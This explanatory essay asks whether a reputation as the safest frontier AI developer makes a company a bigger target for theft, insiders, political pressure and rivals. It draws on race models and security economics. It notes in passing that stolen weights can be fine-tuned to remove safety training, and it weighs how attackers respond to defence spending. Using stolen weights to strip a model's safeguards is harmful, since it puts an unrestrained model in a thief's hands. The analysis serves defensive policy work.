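# Does being publicly known as the safest frontier AI developer make it a bigger target?

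## What does it mean to be publicly known as the safest AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Only a few companies fit that description at the end of 2026, and three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make the strongest models. Some people who worry about the harm advanced AI could do want the public, researchers or governments to support whichever of these companies takes the danger most seriously. They hope that the most careful company will then build the most powerful systems first, or at least have more influence over how the others build theirs. But a company with so much depending on it could also become a more attractive target for spies, disloyal staff, politicians and competitors.

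People disagree about this partly because they have different attackers in mind. A foreign intelligence service that wants the best model will presumably target whichever company has it, regardless of safety policy. If most attackers think that way, being known as the safest developer adds no danger beyond what the company's capability already creates, and may even reduce the danger by attracting money and people for defence. The opposing argument is that the reputation brings support that makes the company a more attractive target. Talent and money improve its models, government favour shows a foreign service which company its adversary relies on, and rivals would like to damage its good name. Both arguments are complicated by displacement, which is an attacker's shift to another target when the first becomes harder or less rewarding to attack. If the favoured company defends itself well,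 thieves may turn to the next-best company, whose model may be nearly as good and worse guarded.

Some people reject the premise. They think no frontier developer is careful enough to deserve backing, and that the least bad one does harm by making the AI race look respectable.

A safety reputation is the public belief that a developer is safer than its rivals. Customers, officials and thieves act on what they believe, so this reputation can have effects even if the belief is false.

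### What a frontier developer has that others want

The most valuable thing to steal is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. Sella Nevo, who studies the protection of AI models at the research organisation RAND, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024) that weights are the end product of computing power, data and research that few organisations can afford. Nevo cited estimates of $78 million in computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. A thief also escapes the developer's controls, because nobody monitors a copy on the thief's own machines, and a modest amount of further training can remove the restraints the developer trained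 in.

Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. Nevo argued that how much this matters depends on the thief. A country trying to keep up economically might gain years from one theft, but it would have to keep stealing to stay level. Someone who wants to use a model for a terrible act needs to steal only one that is good enough.

Training methods may stay useful longer, since they help to build the next model as well as the last one. They are also harder to secure, because a researcher can remember an important idea and take it elsewhere.

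Unreleased models matter because they contain the capabilities that give a developer its lead, measured in time, over the next company. They can also be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety policy. Anthropic's Mythos had already found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, some for under $50 a run. Anyone who stole a model like that before defenders had used it to repair their software would get a tool for breaking into that software as well as the developer's research.

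An AI developer also holds a lot of customer data, a more ordinary target for attackers, and its software connects to the systems of many other organisations. Nevo illustrated how useful a supplier can be to an attacker with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence corrupted one company's software updates and used them to enter more than 200 organisations of its choosing.

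A reputation for safety can also give a developer influence over policy. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team confirming that the company had shared draft text for an AI safety law with a small number of congressional offices. Legislators are more likely to read such a draft if they think its author is the responsible company in the industry. This influence is useful if the advice is good, but it can also allow regulatory capture, in which a company shapes public rules to its own advantage.

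### Safety, security and capability

Safety is how well a developer prevents its models from causing serious harm, through misuse or by their own behaviour. Security is how well a developer protects its models, secrets and systems from theft and tampering. Capability is what the models can do. People often confuse these, which is understandable because safety partly depends on security. If someone steals the weights of a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, they can undo that training.

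The word "security" adds to the confusion because it can mean containing a model or keeping intruders out. When OpenAI described its safeguards in August 2026, it listed security alongside monitoring and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight), but by security it meant limits on what its own models could reach. Such limits can also help keep intruders out, but that is a different threat. The evaluation group METR treats the protection of model weights as a separate element in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and found it in eleven companies' policies.

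A company can rank first on safety but not on security. On the July 2025 scorecard from AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, Anthropic led overall with 27% to Google DeepMind's 21%, but Google DeepMind led on preparation for extreme security threats, with 5% to Anthropic's 3%. A two-point difference on one scorecard is only slight evidence about which company was better defended. But both security scores were close to zero, which the overall ranking doesn't show.

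A reputation for safety is also hard to separate from capability, because the three companies that reviewers tend to grade highest for safety also make the strongest models. If someone breaks into Anthropic, we cannot tell from the break-in alone whether the thief chose it for its safety reputation or because it has one of the best models in the world. Comparing Anthropic with a similarly capable rival that has a weaker safety reputation is more informative, but very few such pairs exist.

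### Who holds the reputation now

Anthropic is publicly known as the safest AI developer, and the best-known evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against absolute standards, not on a curve, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, using the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

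| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

Anthropic's margin over OpenAI is 0.38 points, slightly more than the step from a C to a C+. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it was 0.36. The drop from third place to fourth is much larger, at 0.69. So the index shows three companies doing noticeably more than everyone else, with Anthropic somewhat ahead of the other two. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. In existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match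 or exceed human abilities, Anthropic got a D+.

The institute relied mostly on what companies disclose, had to assume that their official reports were truthful, and could not assess how much they spend on protecting model weights. First place in the index is therefore weak evidence that a company can protect its models from theft.

Another rating puts the two leaders almost level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic on treating them and on governance. Meta received 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, though the index ranks them differently. The scores cover only written commitments,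 and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The index's reviewers judged that the new version retreated from Anthropic's commitment to pause if risks grew too high, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened comparable pledges.

This evidence shows only that Anthropic does somewhat better than companies doing badly, not that it is safe. News coverage of rankings tends to lose this distinction. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), a critical article about Anthropic's military work, opens by calling the company the safest AI company in the world, based on an index that had given it a C+.

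Anthropic encourages its reputation as the safest AI developer. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out the goals by which the company judges itself, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. Many people don't, and some dispute that Anthropic deserves the label at all. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

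Rivals act on safety too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had suspended internal access to a model after failures its tests had missed. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. When that pause ended, OpenAI still held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it checked its models' behaviour and its safeguards on a smaller scale.

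A pause is hard to interpret as evidence of safety, because it may show that a company is cautious or that it had more problems to be cautious about. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured the second reading in August, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Outsiders had no good way to check that claim.

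### From a good grade to a single project

Endorsement means publicly backing one developer over others through statements, rankings, money, staff or government choice. These forms differ in how much effect they have and how hard they are to reverse.

A favourable ranking is the weakest form of public recognition for safety. It changes what people believe about a company, but the next edition can reverse that. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index within about seven months. Stelling and colleagues argue that ratings can still push companies to improve, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

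A public statement goes further, because named people commit themselves to a judgment about one company. The clearest recent example disputes a company's reputation for safety. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signers of a statement against Anthropic's safety branding. The announcement came just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, so the signers presumably thought the reputation mattered to investors.

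An endorsement has a bigger effect when it directs talent and money to the favoured company. Researchers choose to work there, investors fund it, and customers move their business to it. The company gains computing power and expertise, which produce better models and perhaps a longer lead. That gives a thief more to take, whatever the thief thinks about safety.

A government that officially selects a developer could give it a large contract, privileged access to computing power, or a formal role in national security. It might also protect the developer. But officials could then withhold these benefits, as they did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

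The strongest form is to merge projects behind one developer. Rivals would stop training their own frontier models and pool their staff, computers and weights under its direction. That could end the race among them, but a single successful theft could then capture the whole group's work, and there would be no other frontier company to turn to if the merged one went wrong. The merger would also be very hard to undo.

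### Five ways to be a target

Security specialists tend to fear theft by state actors most. A state actor is a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for it. States have patience and money, and they can write laws to help themselves. Nevo gave the example of a Chinese regulation that requires researchers and organisations with a presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, which he said passes them on to its hacking units. A company facing such an attacker may have to defend against attacks that use flaws it doesn't know about.

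Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of its abilities without taking its weights. Someone can do this without breaking in, by opening ordinary customer accounts, sending large numbers of questions and training on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect and may lack the original's safeguards.

An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier with legitimate access who misuses it or is used by others. Nevo illustrated the risk with a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees who can read the weights. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.36, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of at least one leak. The 98% is not a measured rate, but the conclusion that few people should have access does not depend on the exact number. The risk is also not limited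 to the company with the safety reputation. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested.

Political pressure covers threats, orders and inducements from people in power who want a developer to change what it builds, whom it serves or what it says. At its extreme it becomes political capture, in which a government or faction controls what a developer does with its models. Not all pressure is sinister, and some of it has little to do with reputation. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the US government directed Anthropic in 2026 to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, and later asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed that model. Although one was a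 directive and the other a request, the models' capabilities seem to explain both interventions better than reputation does.

Competitive attack is hostile action by rivals, such as hiring away key staff, lobbying against the company's proposals, suing it, or publicising its failures. It is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary competition. A rival that competes for the same customers, recruits and political allies may want to damage the company's good reputation, whereas that reputation is of no particular use to a thief who wants model weights.

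## What would backing a single safety-focused developer achieve?

People who favor backing one careful developer worry about a race. If several companies expect an enormous prize for building very powerful AI first, each has a reason to spend less time on safety than it would without competitors. A company with a year's lead could spend six months studying a model that behaves strangely and still finish first. Supporters hope that talent, money and trust will lengthen the lead of a company that would use the time well.

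A 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten made a version of this argument: a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and wait to deploy anything until it was confident. The post then compared two hypothetical futures, one in which OpenAI builds superintelligence (AI far more able than people) in 2040 and one in which Facebook does so in 2044. Campaigners face a real version of this choice, because shaming AI companies into slowing down will mostly affect the companies that respond to it, and the lead may pass to others that care less.

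A contributor to an online discussion that began the same year was more demanding, arguing that an arms race was "probably a disaster no matter who wins". The contributor wanted the winner to at least be an organisation that could stop "at the brink" to study its system, under a leader willing to give that order, and wanted supporters to extend its lead as far as possible. The contributor thought only DeepMind met these conditions, and had misgivings even about it. Someone making the same argument today would more likely pick Anthropic, so such a judgment can go out of date within a few years.

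Some economic research suggests that backing a developer would enlarge its lead. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards very few producers. A company with more customers can spread the high cost of training more thinly. Skilled researchers and computing power are also scarce, so whatever one company gains, another may lose. Support that brings in customers, researchers or computing power could therefore make further gains easier.

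But the record so far doesn't fit this step well. Astral Codex Ten recounts that people worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. Anthropic raised $580 million in one early round, most of it from people convinced by its safety pitch. So a safety reputation can attract money, but in Anthropic's case the money helped to create another competitor, and the careful people who might have given one company a long lead ended up split among three.

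### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument about racing into a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

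Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, which is roughly the situation of companies that publish test scores. The most capable team then wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

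*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success that the second team values at 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of nearly 0.3, while losing would be worth only 0.25, so it would take the risk. A safety level of 0.4 is therefore the highest the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

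The formula gives these results for other leads and enmities:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, which is what supporters of a single developer hope for. Halving the enmity has the same effect. In the last row, the lead and the enmity both grow by half, and the leader is no safer than before. An endorsement that helps one company but makes the others more hostile to it could have this result.

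The number of teams also affects the risk. If µ and *e* are both 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number. They were also surprised to find that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If neither of two teams knows its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%.

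The model supports giving one developer a long lead, but not choosing a careful developer over others, because all the teams in it have the same preferences. The leader uses its whole lead to improve safety because a disaster would hurt it too. A real company could instead use its lead to increase profit or build a still more powerful model. The case for backing the most safety-minded developer therefore depends on evidence that it would behave differently from other developers.

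If the careful company is in second place, support would at first narrow the gap, and in the model a narrower gap makes the leader less safe. Safety improves only once the careful company has overtaken its rival and built a lead. With three companies close together at the front, that could take a long time.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The teams choose once, whereas real companies can react to each other for years, and nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on these scales. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a later model in which two countries choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It includes a separate measure of how much the winner gains over the loser, so the danger of a risky win can outweigh the benefit. AI Impacts, a research group, objects to an earlier step, the inference that going fast must be in developers'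 interest because many of them are doing it. They may be making a mistake, and someone who assumes that they have no choice will not try to persuade them to slow down.

### How the other developers might react

Backing one company leaves the others further behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave when they fall behind. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

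Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, far more than the 2.4 units a player could earn in any round. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

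The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to play more safely than those facing 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. A separate test of people's attitudes to risk also didn't predict their choices. The 10% group, added later, seems to have chosen Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

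The result in the paper's title is fairly weak and comes from exploratory analysis done after these failures. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for first-round choices and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. The pattern disappeared or slightly reversed when the player had just chosen Unsafe. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

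Imitation was much clearer. In that simpler analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this association may not be causal, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. Their participants were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, playing a short game in which the risk fell only on the person who took it. An AI company's mistakes can harm everyone else, so the company may have even less reason to hold back.

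The experiment is weak evidence that developers nobody endorses would become reckless if left behind, and stronger evidence that they would watch what the favoured company does. If this holds outside the laboratory, a leader that visibly takes its time could make its rivals more careful, while one that hurries could undo the benefit of its lead.

In practice, rivals have both raced and supported slowing down. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. On this account, Anthropic's existence as a safer alternative did not calm the race and probably sped it up. But Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him and promised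 to match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators. Amodei also wanted a waiver from US competition law so that the companies could coordinate. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that in November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. A company can make such promises and proposals while still training as fast as it can, but they do at least show that a rival need not respond to a careful competitor by speeding up.

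Foreign governments may be harder to reassure. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against a Western race for AI dominance, argues that such a race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Customers and researchers who prefer one American company are unlikely to change Beijing's plans, but a US government that presented the same company as its means of beating China might well change them.

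### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A rival could go further than slowing down and help a careful leader. OpenAI promised to do this in its Charter, the statement of principles that it first published in April 2018, according to the software developer Willison (2026). The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The company would work out the details case by case, but the promise would typically apply once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

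In the race model, a company that dropped out and backed the leader would leave one fewer competitor, reduce enmity and add to the leader's capability. This could make sense even for a company that cared only about itself, because if it had no real chance of winning, it might as well lose to a leader with time to be careful.

The Charter does not say who judges whether another project is safety-conscious or who estimates its chance of success, so OpenAI decides when the promise applies. A company under pressure from investors could conclude that its rival's values fell short, or that it was just as close to AGI itself. The promise also covers only a project that is about to succeed, so it would not help a careful company build a lead in the years before that.

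The promise's current status is unclear. In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which leaves the promise out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker, because a company can collaborate on a problem while continuing to compete.

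However, Altman's document does not say that it replaces the Charter, and OpenAI has a legal reason to keep the older text. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the new company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. It is unclear whether a court would make OpenAI help a competitor on that basis, and the memorandum does not specify how the promise would work. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to the commitment and to explain how it had prepared to carry it out.

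So the promise formally still stands, but relying on it would be unwise. Anyone who endorses a careful developer should assume that the other companies will keep competing.

### One Western project or several

The fullest analysis of what would happen if the other developers left the race is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presented it as a rough research note. The researchers compared a single Western project, closely tied to the US government, with several competing ones.

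A single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps by less than one might think, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible, and some customers will pay for a safer product.

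The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling the West's computing power might speed up the project and give it a longer lead that it could later use to pause. But the project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might merge its own projects in response. A government that has justified the merger by the need to beat China may also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, however far ahead it is.

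The researchers worried most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would work more closely with the government. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. Good rules might reduce the danger, but the researchers had seen no plan that looked nearly strong enough, and they asked what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring its rules.

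The researchers thought a single project would be harder to steal from but also a more attractive target. It would have fewer separate systems to protect and could draw on the government's best security. But it would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready, and a very large project might have so many staff and buildings that it was easier to get into. The researchers could not say which effect would be larger, but they thought better security would do more to stop weak thieves than strong ones. China would be among the most capable attackers and would have an even stronger motive than before.

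Their best guess was that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They were very unsure of this, and thought that how well projects were designed mattered more than how many there were.

Endorsing a private company is a much weaker step than centralising AI development. The other companies keep their staff, computers and models, so endorsement would not bring most of the reduction in racing expected from centralising. It would also avoid most of the danger from concentrated power, because competitors can still expose the favoured company's mistakes and sell to customers it turns away, and supporters can change their minds.

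The point about theft only partly applies here. If support improves a company's models, there is more to steal, as there would be in a single project. But researchers' support does not bring the government's best security with it. The company would have to pay for better protection itself or persuade the government to provide it.

The tension between safety and power also applies here, and it grows with the strength of the endorsement. A long lead gives a careful company time, but it also gives that company power over everyone else. Forethought suggested ways to limit how far any leader gets ahead, such as making it sell the weights of weaker models to its competitors. Someone who accepts the argument from lead time would want nearly the opposite. The choice depends on whether one is more afraid of a company losing control of its AI or of a company keeping control and misusing it. In *AGI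 and World Government*, Forethought opposed private leadership altogether and preferred that the first AGI project belong to a coalition of governments.

### Would the backed developer use its lead well?

The whole case depends on the leader slowing down at a point when doing so will be expensive. Astral Codex Ten quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that the best course close to superintelligence might be to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail. It also notes that Google had been taking away DeepMind's autonomy. A founder who wants to pause may be unable to if someone else can overrule him.

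Anthropic has tried to guard against this. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that when the company went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Outside shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders and order the company to hurry. But the arrangement only allows Anthropic to pause and doesn't require it to, and the company has dropped its earlier commitment to pause on its own.

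OpenAI's history gives reason to doubt boards in general. Its directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Although that dispute was not about giving up a lead for safety, it shows that staff and investors can defeat a board that has the formal power to act. An endorsement would make this harder to avoid, since a company that attracts more money and staff also has more people who stand to lose from a delay.

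Even if the leading developer does pause, it will only delay the danger unless it uses the time to find safety methods that others will adopt or to persuade governments to act. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay addressed to supporters of racing, asks what good it does to reach AGI first and then stand by while rivals catch up. If the next company is a year behind, a careful leader has at most a year before someone less careful has a similar system, and less if a thief copies its model.

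The backed developer may also not be much safer than the others. The Future of Life Institute's index and the rating by Stelling and colleagues both put Anthropic only slightly ahead of OpenAI. If these ratings are about right, moving the lead from OpenAI to Anthropic would change little. Anthropic's D+ for existential safety is also discouraging, since that grade covers the situation in which it is supposed to use the extra time. Keeping the lead away from the lowest-rated companies would matter much more, and endorsing any of the top three might do that about equally well.

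A developer can also change after people have backed it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity and attracted researchers and donors on that basis. By the time Gioino (2026) reviewed its mission statements in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, the company had restructured its for-profit business and removed the word "safely" from its mission. The new wording does not prove that OpenAI's models became more dangerous, but its early supporters had no way to take back the lead they had helped it build.

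## Why would a reputation change how hard a company is attacked?

When support helps a careful developer build better models, thieves have more to steal. They may or may not try harder or succeed more often, because the developer can use some of that support for defence and the thieves can choose another company. Economists have studied the same problem in terrorism, car theft and online crime, and their models help separate the effect of a good reputation from the effect of a valuable product.

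### What an attack costs and brings in

Suppose that a company has spent *d* on defence and an attacker spends effort *a* on breaking in. The attacker succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*), so equal spending gives an even chance. Success is worth *V* to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs 1. The attacker's expected profit is

*V* × *a*/(*a* + *d*) − *a*.

Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of success than the one before, so the attacker should stop when one more unit would bring in only what it costs. An extra unit brings in *Vd*/(*a* + *d*)². Setting this equal to 1 gives the best effort:

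*a* = √(*Vd*) − *d*.

With that effort, the chance of success is 1 − √(*d*/*V*). Both results hold only when *d* is below *V*. If the company spends *V* or more, even the first unit of effort costs the attacker at least as much as it brings in, so the attacker doesn't attack.

In an illustrative example, a developer's model is worth 100 to a thief, and the developer has spent 25 on defence. The thief spends 25 and succeeds half the time. An endorsement then brings in researchers and money, the developer's models improve, and their value to the thief rises to 144. If defence stays at 25, the thief now succeeds 58% of the time. The developer must raise its defence to 36 to bring the chance back to 50%. Even then, if the developer loses as much as the thief gains, its expected loss is 72 instead of 50, because a successful thief takes more. The developer would have to spend about 61 on defence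 to bring its expected loss back to 50.

Now suppose the reputation doesn't affect the models and only makes the company a slightly more attractive target, raising the prize from 100 to 105. The thief's chance of success rises to about 51%.

| Value to the thief | Defence | Thief's effort | Chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 105 | 25 | 26 | 51% | 54 |
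| 144 | 25 | 35 | 58% | 84 |
| 144 | 36 | 36 | 50% | 72 |
| 144 | 61 | 33 | 35% | 50 |

The contrast between 58% and 51% depends on assuming that better models add 44% to the value of the prize and reputation alone adds 5%, and nobody has measured either number. The chance of a successful attack rises slowly with the value of the prize, whatever the source of that value. If the prize is worth 44% more, the chance rises by only about eight percentage points, but the expected loss grows by more than two-thirds.

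The value *V* is what the thief can get out of the model, which may be very different from what the developer spent on it. Herley (2016) pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals often find it hard to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so someone with stolen bank passwords also needs accomplices to move the money out of reach, and the passwords sell for very little. A criminal with stolen model weights would need either suitable computers to run them or a buyer. A government or a competing developer already has the computers, so the same weights are probably worth much more to it.

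### How much defence a company will buy

Zhuang and Bier (2007) showed in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* that better defence can either discourage attackers or make them try harder. An attacker facing a stronger defence may add effort to make up for the lower chance of success, or cut back because the attack has become less profitable. In the simple model above, effort is highest when defence is a quarter of the prize. If the prize is 100, raising defence from 4 to 25 increases the thief's effort from 16 to 25, and raising it to 64 brings effort back down to 16. The chance of success falls from 80% to 50% to 20%. A company may therefore be better protected than it was last year even though it is under heavier attack.

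In this model, a self-interested company minimising the sum of its expected loss and defence costs would also spend a quarter of the prize on defence. That is 25 for a prize of 100 and 36 for a prize of 144. The developer in the example would therefore raise its defence only to 36 after the endorsement, leaving the thief an even chance of success.

Gordon and Loeb reached a similar conclusion in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, using a model in which the attacker does not react to defence. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both taught, a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of its expected loss on protecting information. That result depends on their assumptions, and under looser ones, spending as much as the whole expected loss can be justified.

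This advice is based only on the firm's own losses. Someone who steals a dangerous model may also harm outsiders, and the developer won't pay for all of that harm. If a theft in the example harmed outsiders as much as the company, the best amount to spend on defence, counting everyone's losses, would be 100, which is enough to deter the thief. A company counting only its own losses would still spend 25. Supporters who fund a developer because they trust it may hope it will count outsiders' losses too.

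### What a safety reputation changes

A safety reputation most plausibly makes a company a more valuable target by attracting talented people, who build better models. This effect is indirect, since any developer that hired the same people and built the same models would be equally worth stealing from. The developer can also offset it by strengthening its defences. In the theoretical model, an attack's chance of success depends on the ratio of defence to value, so a company that increases its defence at the same rate as the value of its AI models is no easier to steal from than before, though it would lose more if an attack succeeded.

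Symbolic value depends more directly on reputation. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, noted that terrorists may prefer famous targets, such as the Statue of Liberty, out of proportion to the damage they could do there. Some computer hackers also take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, so better defence makes a target more attractive to them. Such a hacker might enjoy showing that even the "safest" AI company can't protect its secrets. Symbolic value matters little to a spy who wants to use stolen weights, because publicity would alert the developer and its government.

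Attackers also act on what they believe about a company's defences. Many people do not distinguish safety from security, so a thief may assume that a developer known for caution guards its models well. In the example, a thief who wrongly believed that the developer had spent 100 instead of 25 would not attack, so the reputation would protect the company at no extra cost until someone tested its defences.

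A thief might also underestimate a company's defence because the company publishes its own failures or employs many academics used to sharing their work. If the thief believes the defence is only 4, the expected profit rises from 25 to 64. If the same effort put into another crime would earn a profit of 30, the attack seems worthwhile only because of this mistake. But the thief would also prepare too little, spending 16 and succeeding only 39% of the time. A company that looks weaker than it is would therefore face more attacks, many of them poorly prepared.

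Such beliefs are awkward to correct. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are vulnerable. Extra protection makes a vulnerable site safer, but attackers who notice the spending can infer where the weakness was.

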